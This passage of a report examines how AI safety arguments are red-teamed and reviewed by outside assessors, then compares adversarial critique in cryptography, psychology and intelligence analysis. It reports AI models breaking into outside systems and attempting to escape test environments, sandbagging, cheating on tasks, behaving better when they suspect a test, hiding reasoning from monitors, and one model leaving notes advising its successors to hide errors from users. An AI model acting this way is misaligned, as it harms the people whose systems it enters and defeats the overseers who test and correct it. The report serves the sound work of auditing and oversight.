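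Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a different company, had already identified its target as real but treated access as permitted. Further signs that the company was real made no difference, but a notice forbidding access reduced the share of replays in which the model touched the company's system from 69 to 23 per cent. The two models needed different corrections, and the researchers could test this only by changing the situation and rerunning the models.

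Anthropic gives a simple reason for its auditors' failure to foresee the incidents. They had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted systems. It is less sure why Mythos 5 behaved as it did, and found no single root cause. It considered several possibilities:

- Many training tasks are simulations, so models may have learned to assume that they are in one. In about 0.025 per cent of its training episodes, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest acts in this way. Some of these tasks had no available solution.
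- Training may have rewarded biased reasoning. But milder forms of it did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the training did not directly encourage it.
- Anthropic had left out some tasks designed to teach models to respect limits, because it suspected that they made the model lazy. It now thinks this was a mistake that probably contributed to the problem.

Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 with those tasks and one without. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version more useful, so the company released it.

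The company has since added three simulated scenarios to its pre-release tests. The table shows how often three of its models misbehaved in them.

| Scenario | What counts as failure | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag exercise with no permitted solution | A severely harmful act, such as breaking into an outside system | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| Task that cannot be completed inside a closed computing environment | An attempt to get out | 59% | 15% | 0% |
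| Simplified copy of the 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models | Attacking the simulated Hugging Face | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An auditor who ran only the last scenario would have seen no failures from Mythos 5, however many times they ran it. Yet the scenario can expose bad behaviour, since a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in its rewards carried out the attack in 38 per cent of runs. A planted flaw can therefore also be used to show that a test can produce a failure when there is one to find.

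The automated auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic does not know how often such situations arise outside its tests, so the percentages are not estimates of how often the models would do harm in ordinary use. Anthropic also plans to test tasks lasting thousands of steps and groups of agents working together.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it recognises a test. One of Treutlein and colleagues' saboteur models refused a forbidden request after reasoning that the situation might be a test, and that good behaviour might earn it more freedom to commit sabotage later. Its written reasoning was the only evidence of this motive, because the refusal itself was correct.

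A model may also behave worse in an environment it takes to be simulated. In Anthropic's capture-the-flag scenario, whenever Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, its reasoning treated at least part of the situation as fake. The newer models also did serious harm only when they described the environment as simulated. Because it was in fact simulated, Anthropic cannot tell from these runs how they would behave in a real system. During the real incident, Mythos 5 had also wrongly described its environment as simulated.

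One response is to make tests more realistic. Anthropic added countermeasures against test recognition to Petri in January 2026, and in March it described a way to measure how easily Petri's test conversations can be distinguished from real use. But models will be harder to fool as they get better at spotting small inconsistencies.

Researchers can also change how real a situation looks and see whether the model acts differently, as Anthropic did when it replayed the incidents. Developers can keep watching models outside tests, too. Anthropic now uses monitors that halt evaluation and training runs if a model probes the limits of its environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. This safeguard is reasonable only if the monitor can stop the model before it does serious damage.

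### Testing systems that do not exist yet

A red team can give a present system a property that a future one might have, since it cannot attack the future system itself. Taylor and colleagues trained their models to sandbag without reasoning about it in writing because more capable models may be able to do so. A human can also play the future system. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), an expert planted flaws in research, and human auditors who could run experiments fully identified them in only 17 per cent of cases.

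These substitutes test for the problems that researchers expect. If a future model fails in some other way, the tests will provide little evidence about that failure, and a worst-case argument on paper may be more useful.

Researchers often use smaller or older models because they are cheaper and easier to modify. The main results of *AuditBench* come from a single model, Llama 3.3 70B, and both of Taylor and colleagues' sandbaggers were versions of that model. If a plan fails on such a model, its proponents have to explain why it would work on a more capable one. A plan may also succeed only because the model was too weak to defeat it. For example, a small agent might never get past a monitor because it cannot write convincing sabotage.

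Testing a plan on models of several sizes would show whether it gets less reliable as the models improve, but it would not rule out the sudden failure that ARC feared in models larger than any tested.

### Testers who share the builders' assumptions

Developers who assume that a model will give up when a task is impossible have little reason to test what happens when it doesn't. If the red team makes the same assumption, more trials will not help, because none of them will include an impossible task.

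Bringing in people from elsewhere is one remedy. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, and Anthropic said it was especially valuable to compare notes with other developers on tests of how models behave in difficult, high-stakes situations. Researchers at competing companies may still have learned the same methods and overlook the same problems. (How much access and independence outside testers need is a matter for the next section.)

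Testers can also base scenarios on failures that have happened elsewhere. Anthropic modeled its third new scenario on the attack by OpenAI's agents, so its own staff did not have to think of it.

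## How do outside assessors check AI companies' safety arguments?

When a company argues that its model is safe, outside assessors can criticise the written argument, question the people behind it and test the model and its safeguards. The best-documented examples are reviews by METR, a non-profit that split off from the Alignment Research Center in 2023.

In August 2025, Anthropic gave METR a draft of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, a long argument about its Claude Opus 4 models. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. They examined nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. They also claimed more generally that Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, could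 not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

### The assumption that turned out to be wrong

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the full text of the risk report, the redactions it planned for the public version, a draft review by an internal team and sample data from its alignment tests. METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its assessment would depend on. One was that training had not penalised the model for writing about deception or other misbehaviour in its reasoning. To check Anthropic's answers, METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen them. It had completed only one interview by publication, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

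Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for writing down bad intentions may learn to stop writing them down without giving them up. A critic with only the document could have questioned Anthropic's assumption but could not have found the evidence against it.

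METR's main remaining objection was to the claim about hidden reasoning. A model might need to write out a plan for elaborate sabotage, but METR thought that Opus 4 could in theory do simpler, "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without Anthropic's tests revealing it. METR also thought that Anthropic had given too much weight to its success in auditing games, because the planted behaviours were broad, common and easy to trigger.

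An earlier version of METR's review listed 23 issues, six of which METR considered significant. The published version lists 12, three of them significant. Some of the 12 were new, so more than half of the original issues were dropped. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low.

### What a revision can fix

The two organisations repeated the exercise for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR reviewed Anthropic's original argument and then the revision Anthropic made in response, and published both reviews.

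METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) makes two major objections. The first is that Anthropic's alignment tests might have missed misbehaviour, since many used artificial scenarios and Anthropic had not analysed in depth whether the model recognised them as artificial. METR's own evidence for this came from measuring how long a task the model could complete. It found that Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although its checks on the two models were not identical.

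The second objection is that Anthropic had little evidence that the model was too weak to carry out serious sabotage. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees believed that the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. But five of them had originally said this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them.

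Anthropic's private answers resolved some of METR's other doubts. Anthropic had used an automated scan to look for training tasks that rewarded seeking power. The scan had failed on 4 per cent of the tasks, but a basic human check suggested that these were no more worrying than the rest, and METR downgraded the issue. Anthropic also disclosed that its test of covert sabotage had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected errors.

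Anthropic's revision removed two significant issues and six minor ones, as METR (2026) recorded in its second review.

| METR's objection | After Anthropic's revision |
|---|---|
| Misalignment could come from stages of training other than reinforcement learning | Removed |
| Anthropic should say which abilities sabotage would require, in terms that a test could refute | Removed |
| The model may recognise artificial tests | Remained |
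| Anthropic had not fully measured how well the model can reason without revealing it | Remained |
| The staff survey was weak evidence about the model's abilities | Remained |

The first two objections were about gaps in the argument that rewriting could fill. Addressing the others would mostly require new experiments, and Anthropic had less than a week between receiving METR's draft review and sending its revision.

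METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, even though its first review had called it "uncertain" whether Opus 4.6 could hide misaligned goals from the tests. It could accept the conclusion because Anthropic had given several partly separate reasons for it, whereas the debate-based safety case described earlier depends on every claim being true. However, METR pointed out that Anthropic's arguments about three of the eight routes to catastrophe relied on the same doubtful alignment tests.

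METR was also more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that nobody has before a release.

METR does not always agree with the company. In a May 2026 review, it found that Anthropic's argument about the risks of AI automating research did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). METR's doubts about the alignment tests also now look well founded, because those tests did not predict the break-ins by later Claude models described in the previous section. The break-ins don't show that METR was wrong about Opus 4.6 itself.

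In its reviews of the Opus 4.6 argument, METR recommended that Anthropic red-team its monitoring. On 26 March, two weeks after publishing those reviews, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks red-teaming part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and had found several new vulnerabilities. A written review can identify a safeguard that the argument depends on, and a red team can then test whether the safeguard works.

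### Four assessors inside OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR researchers and one from another non-profit investigated at OpenAI's offices. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had six days on site in total and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators continuing, "employee-like access".

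On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI linked these agreements to the White House Accord, in which AI companies voluntarily accepted independent assessment of their safety controls. The AI newsletter thezvi quotes the terms at length.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
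| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months; agreed claims, models and periods |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that its own tests missed | One training run; narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
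| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Written mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

OpenAI and METR also intend to assess OpenAI's monitoring again but had not settled the scope. Transluce may return for about eight weeks in early 2027.

### Apollo's four claims

Apollo is sending six people. They will write one report on the first of the claims below and another on the other three:

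1. Training did not encourage subversion.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not provoke subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind subversion.

To check the first claim, Apollo has to see what training rewarded. OpenAI has agreed to provide relevant code and data, and the rewards and available reasoning from training runs, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo has a specific reason to look, because OpenAI had reported that during training GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

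To check the second claim, Apollo needs access to the models as well as OpenAI's test results, since weak tests would find nothing even if a behaviour were present. It can query versions saved at different stages of training, which may show when the behaviour appeared.

The third claim depends on records of how OpenAI's staff use the models and what its monitors have flagged. These records are reassuring only if the monitors work. If models attempted subversion five times and the monitors had an independent 50 per cent chance of catching each attempt, the monitors would miss all five only 3 per cent of the time (0.5⁵). If that chance were 10 per cent, they would miss all five 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵).

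The fourth claim therefore affects how far assessors can rely on the third. To check it, Apollo needs the model's original reasoning, not a summary, and needs to know whether training discouraged the model from writing some thoughts down. METR needed the same information from Anthropic.

OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but not simply because the information is unfavourable. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to redact confidential material, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but again not simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect those conclusions, and each report will list the questions Apollo could not assess.

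Under a further restriction, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer said that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo could not publish that without records of the outage or OpenAI's confirmation. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

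### Is this employee-like access?

Several researchers said OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, called the scopes "very narrow" in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. She said that only two assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, the company's internal chat. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

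Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. thezvi welcomed the assessments and the choice of assessors, but objected that none of the four would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

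OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

The critics are right about the promise, since an ordinary employee can talk to colleagues without the company's approval. But Apollo may still find strong evidence against one of the four claims. A training task that rewarded sabotage would refute the first claim, even if Apollo couldn't read the company's chat. The restrictions are a bigger problem when Apollo finds nothing, because the reader then has to ask whether it looked in the right place.

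### Anthropic's version

Anthropic had made the same commitment in September and announced its first embedded team on 15 October. Six METR employees received office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers.

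Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague. On paper, these terms are much closer to employee-level access than OpenAI's, but they apply only to METR. SecureBio, a non-profit that is reviewing Anthropic's argument about chemical and biological weapons, has a narrower task and needs approval to publish. A partnership with Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, is at an early stage.

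### Flaws that restrictions hide

METR could find weak reasoning and vague claims by reading Anthropic's documents, but it needed further answers to learn about the pressure on Opus 4's reasoning and the errors in the sabotage test for Opus 4.6.

Even Anthropic's exclusion of model architecture could matter, because whether a model can reason in secret depends partly on its architecture. METR's 2025 checklist asked the company to confirm that the model did not do an especially large amount of computation between the words it wrote, since it might use that computation for secret reasoning. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

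When assessors may speak only to employees on an approved list, they are most likely to miss problems that nobody thought to include in the review's scope. Assessors can ask for a missing document only if they suspect it exists, but an engineer who has seen something odd can mention it unprompted. Suppose one employee in twenty knows about a problem. An assessor who interviews one employee at random has a 95 per cent chance of missing it, and with twenty random interviews the chance falls to about 36 per cent. More interviews may not help if the company chooses the interviewees and favours, even unintentionally, those who work on the official safety argument.

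When assessors divide the work, each can do its own part well while nobody checks whether the overall conclusion follows from the combined evidence. For example, Apollo will rely partly on what OpenAI's monitors flagged, but there is not yet an agreement for METR to assess those monitors. The assessors could reduce this risk by sharing findings and writing a joint account of which conclusions depend on the same evidence.

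Redactions hide evidence from readers but not from the assessor. METR reduced this problem in its Opus 4.6 review by describing the redacted passages in general terms and reporting that they had little influence on its conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR, but they don't have to guess whether the main evidence was removed.

### Who controls the findings?

The terms for publishing assessors' findings have varied widely, even for METR. In June, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, later tested OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The public received a broad summary of the 61-page report given to OpenAI.

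| Assessment | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|
| METR on Claude Opus 4, October 2025 | Anthropic reviewed the text for confidential information and changed nothing |
| METR on Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Anthropic could redact or veto; METR reworded one minor issue |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring, October 2026 | OpenAI could redact, and the assessors could not independently disclose the redactions |
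| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto; METR can dispute redactions publicly |
| Apollo's embedded team at OpenAI | OpenAI can request redactions and must confirm some staff accounts; Apollo can explain the effects |

A company's veto over publication can influence a review even if the company never uses it, because assessors may soften a criticism to get the rest published, and readers would not know. Some confidentiality is still necessary, since assessors may work with several competing companies and attackers may target them. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, though it believes nobody obtained sensitive information. Letting the company redact only specific categories of information addresses most of this concern without giving it control over the verdict.

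Payment is the most obvious threat to independence. METR accepts no funding from AI companies and relies on donors and public institutions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Anthropic's criteria require that evaluators not depend on it financially, but Accenture, which owns Faculty, and Anthropic have each committed at least a billion dollars to developing new safeguards together. Goodfire's work for OpenAI resembles a contract to improve models more than an audit. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

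Assessors who take no money still need the company's permission to see its next model. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists assessments for 12 OpenAI releases between August 2024 and July 2026. Long experience makes Apollo better at the work but also gives it more to lose if OpenAI stops inviting it. Some evidence suggests that assessors can resist this pressure. METR criticised Anthropic's argument about automated research in May and still received much wider access in October, and Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 when it could not draw a conclusion from its tests. But these cases don't show which assessors the companies passed over because they expected harsher assessments.

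Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that banks do not choose their examiners. Critics of private AI auditors point to conflicts of interest in accounting and want governments to regulate AI companies instead. Short of that, an outside body could choose the assessors from a list of qualified organisations and set the minimum access they receive.

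## What have other fields learned from setting critics against authors?

Cryptographers publish their designs and invite strangers to break them. Rival psychologists have designed experiments together, businesses have appointed devil's advocates, and in 1976 the CIA let outsiders write a competing assessment of the Soviet Union. The results varied widely, mainly because only some fields have exact criteria for a successful criticism.

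### Breaking codes in public

In December 2016, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened a contest for encryption and digital-signature methods that even a quantum computer could not break. NIST admitted 69 entries to the first round and published their designs in full. It invited anyone to attack them, including rival entrants, and attackers broke several within weeks.

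They could do this because cryptographers already agreed on what a break is. Some of the entries let two computers establish a secret key over an open line. To define security for such a method, cryptographers describe a game. The attacker sees everything sent over the line, plus a string of bits that is equally likely to be the real key or random noise, and has to say which it is. Guessing succeeds half the time, so the measure of an attack is its advantage over guessing:

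advantage = | P(correct) − 1/2 |.

Each entrant also had to state how much computation a successful attack would need. At the lowest of NIST's five security levels, an attack had to require at least as much computation as searching through the keys of AES-128, a standard cipher with 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible keys.

In cryptography, an attack that needs less computation than a cipher's designers claimed refutes their claim, even if they consider the attack unrealistic. The attacker's reputation doesn't matter, because anyone can run the program and see whether it recovers the key. Partial success also counts. An attack that cuts the work from 2¹²⁸ operations to 2¹¹⁰ is still impractical, but it shows how much of the safety margin is gone.

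One entry, SIKE, used a 2011 idea called SIDH. Two parties start from the same public elliptic curve, a mathematical object whose points can be added together. Each follows a secret route of small steps to another curve and publishes where the route ends. Working out the route from its two ends seemed very hard. But to reach a shared secret, each party also had to publish where the route takes certain points of the starting curve. *MCSI* (2026) explains that this extra information made it possible to break the scheme.

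Specialists had suspected for years that these torsion points might be a weakness. In *Improved torsion-point attacks on SIDH variants* (2020), de Quehen, Kutas and colleagues used them to break a related scheme for groups of six or more, but stressed that they had found no weakness in SIKE. In early July 2022, NIST advanced SIKE to the fourth round of its contest. Before the end of the month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered a SIKE key at the lowest security level in about an hour on a single processor core.

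*POKEx* (2026) outlines the attack, which guesses the secret route one short piece at a time. A theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997 makes it possible to check each guess. The attacker combines two curves into a two-dimensional object and sees whether it splits into two curves again, which in practice happens only if the guess was right. In the smallest version of SIKE, one party's route had 137 steps with about three choices at each. That makes about 3¹³⁷, or 2 × 10⁶⁵, possible routes, but checking each step separately takes at most about 3 × 137, or 411, checks.

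Other researchers soon extended the attack to every version of SIDH, and the designers of SIKE withdrew it. A related method, CSIDH, was unaffected because it does not involve publishing the extra points that the attack used, so the break also showed designers that they should avoid publishing them.

However, SIKE had survived more than four years of attacks in the contest, and the idea behind it had survived eleven, even though the theorem used to break it was older than both. David Jao, one of the inventors of SIDH, said afterwards that cryptographers, himself included, did not know enough of the relevant mathematics. Adding more reviewers with the same training would not have solved this. When Google and Cloudflare tried SIKE on real web traffic in 2019, they took the simpler precaution of combining it with an established method, so an attacker would have had to break both.

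### Paying people to find mistakes

In most research, it is easier to make a mistake than to find one. In 2010, the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that growth averaged −0.1 per cent in advanced countries whose public debt exceeded 90 per cent of national income. Supporters of austerity in Europe cited the paper. Three years later, a graduate student, Thomas Herndon, obtained their spreadsheet and found that a formula had left out five countries. When he and two colleagues corrected this and changed some other choices they disagreed with, the average rose to 2.2 per cent.

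Malte Elson, a psychologist at the University of Bern, uses this case in Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors* to argue that science deals badly with its errors. *ERЯOR*, a talk abstract by Elson, Hussey and colleagues, adds that most errors come to light by chance and that researchers seldom have an incentive to look for them. Their project, which started in 2024, borrows the "bug bounty" from the software industry, where companies pay outsiders who report security holes.

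Elson described the payments in an article excerpted on Slashdot. A reviewer receives up to 1,000 Swiss francs for checking a highly cited paper, plus a bonus that depends on how serious the errors are, to a maximum of 2,500 francs. The paper's authors receive 250 francs for preparing files and answering questions, and another 250 if the reviewer finds no errors or only minor ones. The *Alignment Journal*, by contrast, plans to pay for prompt and thorough reviews, whatever they find.

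Paying reviewers by the size of the error encourages them to search for serious mistakes, but also to exaggerate the ones they find. Somebody has to grade the errors, which is easy when a formula omits five countries and harder when a reviewer thinks the authors should have used a different statistical model. Software companies avoid much of this difficulty by asking for a demonstration that the security hole can be exploited.

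An unpaid invitation to report errors may attract very few reports. Ruben Arslan, a psychologist who later joined Elson's project, had put an anonymous form online for people to report errors in his work. He recounts in *Bug Bounty Program* that he received only one report, though it was a good one and led to a published correction. He got more criticism when his papers annoyed people, but he did not want to rely on that, so he began offering money.

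The number of errors found in Elson's project will not measure how common errors are in science. The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* explains that authors must agree to have their papers checked, and those who expect trouble can decline. If reviewers find few serious errors, the literature may be sound, or mostly careful authors may have volunteered. A bounty for flaws in alignment proposals would have the same problem unless the funder made the checks compulsory.

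### Agreeing on the experiment first

In an adversarial collaboration, people with opposing views design a test together and state in advance which results would count against each of them. In his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recalls running experiments with his wife, Anne Treisman, about forty years earlier. Most of the experiments succeeded, but the two still disagreed about what caused the effect they were studying.

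*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the largest attempts at such testing so far. The Cogitate Consortium, which carried it out, brought together supporters of both theories and researchers committed to neither. According to global neuronal workspace theory, we become conscious of something when a network that includes the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, broadcasts it widely. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's capacity to influence itself as a unified whole, and that network is probably towards the back of the brain.

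The two sides agreed on the predictions, the experiment and the criteria for passing or failing before anyone collected the data. Neutral teams then recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. They used three recording methods, one of which used electrodes inside the brains of epilepsy patients.

| Question | Workspace theory predicted | Integrated information theory predicted | Result |
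|---|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers read off what a person sees? | The prefrontal cortex contains the information | The back of the brain is enough | Both regions revealed whether it was a face or an object; only the back reliably revealed which way a face was turned |
| What happens while the image stays on screen? | A burst of prefrontal activity when it appears and another when it disappears | Activity at the back that lasts as long as the image | Some lasting activity at the back; no second prefrontal burst of the predicted kind |
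| Which regions synchronise? | The prefrontal cortex and specialised visual areas, briefly | Areas at the back, for as long as the image lasts | The agreed measure supported neither theory; a later, exploratory one fitted workspace theory better |

The missing second burst was the most serious problem for workspace theory. None of the 655 electrodes in the prefrontal cortex recorded the predicted pattern. The same analysis found that pattern in ten electrodes elsewhere, so the method could detect it. Integrated information theory passed the second test, but only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain recorded activity that lasted as long as the image. The test was lenient, since a single feature of the image, such as its category, was enough to pass. The failure to find lasting synchronisation was more damaging to the theory.

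Ferrante and colleagues gave no overall verdict and invited readers to weigh the evidence. They had foreseen that either side could tie its theory to a different part of the brain and keep the theory's mathematical or computational core, which the experiment did not test directly.

The dispute began before publication. Zimmer (2025), in the *New York Times*, reports that Hakwan Lau, who reviewed the paper for *Nature* and has a theory of his own, thought the consortium had not specified carefully enough where in the brain it would test each prediction. He then helped write an open letter in which 124 experts called integrated information theory pseudoscience and denied that the experiment had tested the theory's central claims. Giulio Tononi, who developed the theory, and his colleagues replied that the letter had "much fervor and little fact".

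The critics' objection about the central claims has merit. A commentary in Nautilus accepts that the experiment left those claims untested, but praises it for making rivals work out together what they would have to overcome. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which comes from a similar project, explains how central claims can go untested. Organisers look for an experiment for which every theory makes a prediction, and the one they find may matter little to any of the theories.

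The method is also slow. Planning for the Cogitate experiment began in 2018, and the main paper appeared in 2025. A 2021 survey counted 29 theories of consciousness, which makes 406 possible pairs. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* concludes that testing a few theories at a time is not a practical way to compare them all when each test takes this long.

Participants in adversarial collaborations seldom abandon their theories. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed people who had taken part in them. About 34 per cent of the answers described a change in belief, 24 per cent described none, and in 41 per cent the participant said it was complicated. Some of these participants had learned when their own idea held and when their opponent's did. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Zimmer that the most one can hope for is that other people change their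 minds. That may be enough for an alignment proposal, because the developer who decides whether to use it need not be the person who wrote it.

### Playing the critic and meaning it

A group that has no experiment to run can still appoint somebody to disagree. In 1986, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared three ways for a group of business students to decide on a company's strategy:

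- In devil's advocacy, half the group makes a recommendation and the other half criticises it. The first half revises the plan until both can accept it.
- In dialectical inquiry, the second half also has to produce a rival plan based on opposite assumptions. The two halves debate the plans and then settle on one.
- In a consensus group, everyone discusses the problem freely until they agree.

Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy both led to better recommendations than consensus did. Dialectical inquiry was also better than devil's advocacy at uncovering good assumptions, presumably because people who must build a plan on opposite assumptions first have to identify the original ones. However, the consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to keep working together and more ready to accept the decision.

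A later paper, *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989), traced the advantage to better use of members' abilities. Groups that used either form of conflict produced significantly better recommendations than their average member had produced alone.

Other researchers compared devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry with giving people only an expert's recommendation. Charles Schwenk pooled these experiments in a 1990 meta-analysis and found that adding a devil's advocate's critique improved decisions. The evidence for dialectical inquiry was less consistent, but Valacich and Schwenk summarise the research in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* as showing that both techniques beat expert advice without conflict. An author with no opponent would therefore benefit from appointing a critic.

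A critic who really disagrees seems to be better still. In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared groups in which one person sincerely held a minority view with groups in which that person had been told to play devil's advocate. They tried three versions of the role, including one in which the advocate believed the assigned position. Sincere dissent led the others to think of more and better solutions than any of the three versions did. In related work, people who faced a devil's advocate tended to think of more arguments for what they already believed. They may have felt that they had already considered the other side.

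Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey found a similar difference among 201 employees and managers. They formed groups of three in which either everyone preferred the same option or one person disagreed with the other two. Some groups also used devil's advocacy. People tend to look for information that supports the choice they already favour, and real disagreement reduced this tendency more than devil's advocacy did. Confidence helped to explain the result, since people who feel sure of a choice have less reason to look for evidence against it.

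These findings are relevant to reviewing proposals through debate, because experimenters often assign the two sides, so at least one debater may be defending something it does not believe. A judge who knows this may discount a good objection because the debater was told which side to argue. But the psychologists studied people making a decision together, and a judge who only listens to a debate might react differently. An AI model told to be a "methodological sceptic" may also not have the same effect on readers as a person who is convinced the plan will fail.

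### Critics chosen for their conclusions

In the mid-1970s, members of a board that advised the US president on intelligence believed that the CIA was underestimating the Soviet Union. The agency's director, George H. W. Bush, agreed to let outside experts study the same secret data as the agency's own analysts. Two panels examined technical questions about Soviet air defences and missile accuracy. A third, which became famous as Team B, examined what the Soviet leaders wanted. It was led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, and its members certainly believed what they argued.

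Team B's report, *Intelligence Community Experiment in Competitive Analysis* (CIA, 1976), stated that the team's members were chosen because they took a gloomier view of the Soviet threat than the agency did. It concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking superiority and preparing to fight and win a nuclear war. It blamed the agency's analysts for concentrating on weapons and for assuming that Soviet leaders thought as Americans did.

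Some of this criticism was sound. A commentary in the agency's files, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, accepts Team B's main complaint, that the agency put too little effort into understanding how Soviet leaders thought, though it calls the charge that analysts had consistently underestimated Soviet aims "far too simplistic". The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) argued that several of the faults Team B identified, such as looking at each weapons programme in isolation, still affect American intelligence.

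Team B's own estimates were less impressive. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the Soviet Union had fewer than half that many. When Team B found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines without using sound, it suggested that the Soviet Union might already have deployed one. Almost no observation could count against an argument like this. The first-strike threat that Team B emphasised also looks doubtful in hindsight. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), Pavel Podvig argues that even a theoretical ability to destroy American missiles would probably have brought the Soviet Union no political gain, because such an attack was so uncertain and the United States had so many other weapons.

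Powerbase's *Team B* quotes the historian Raymond Garthoff, who thought it unsurprising that a panel with such ominous assumptions produced ominous findings. The organisers might have learned more by also appointing a panel that thought the agency too pessimistic. If both panels had objected to the same passage despite their opposite leanings, that would have been much better evidence of a mistake than one panel's objection.

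Nobody could quickly settle who was right, because records of Soviet thinking became available only after the Cold War. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence examined the affair in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), but its members could not fully agree either, and some attached separate views to the report.

### Arguing about catastrophe

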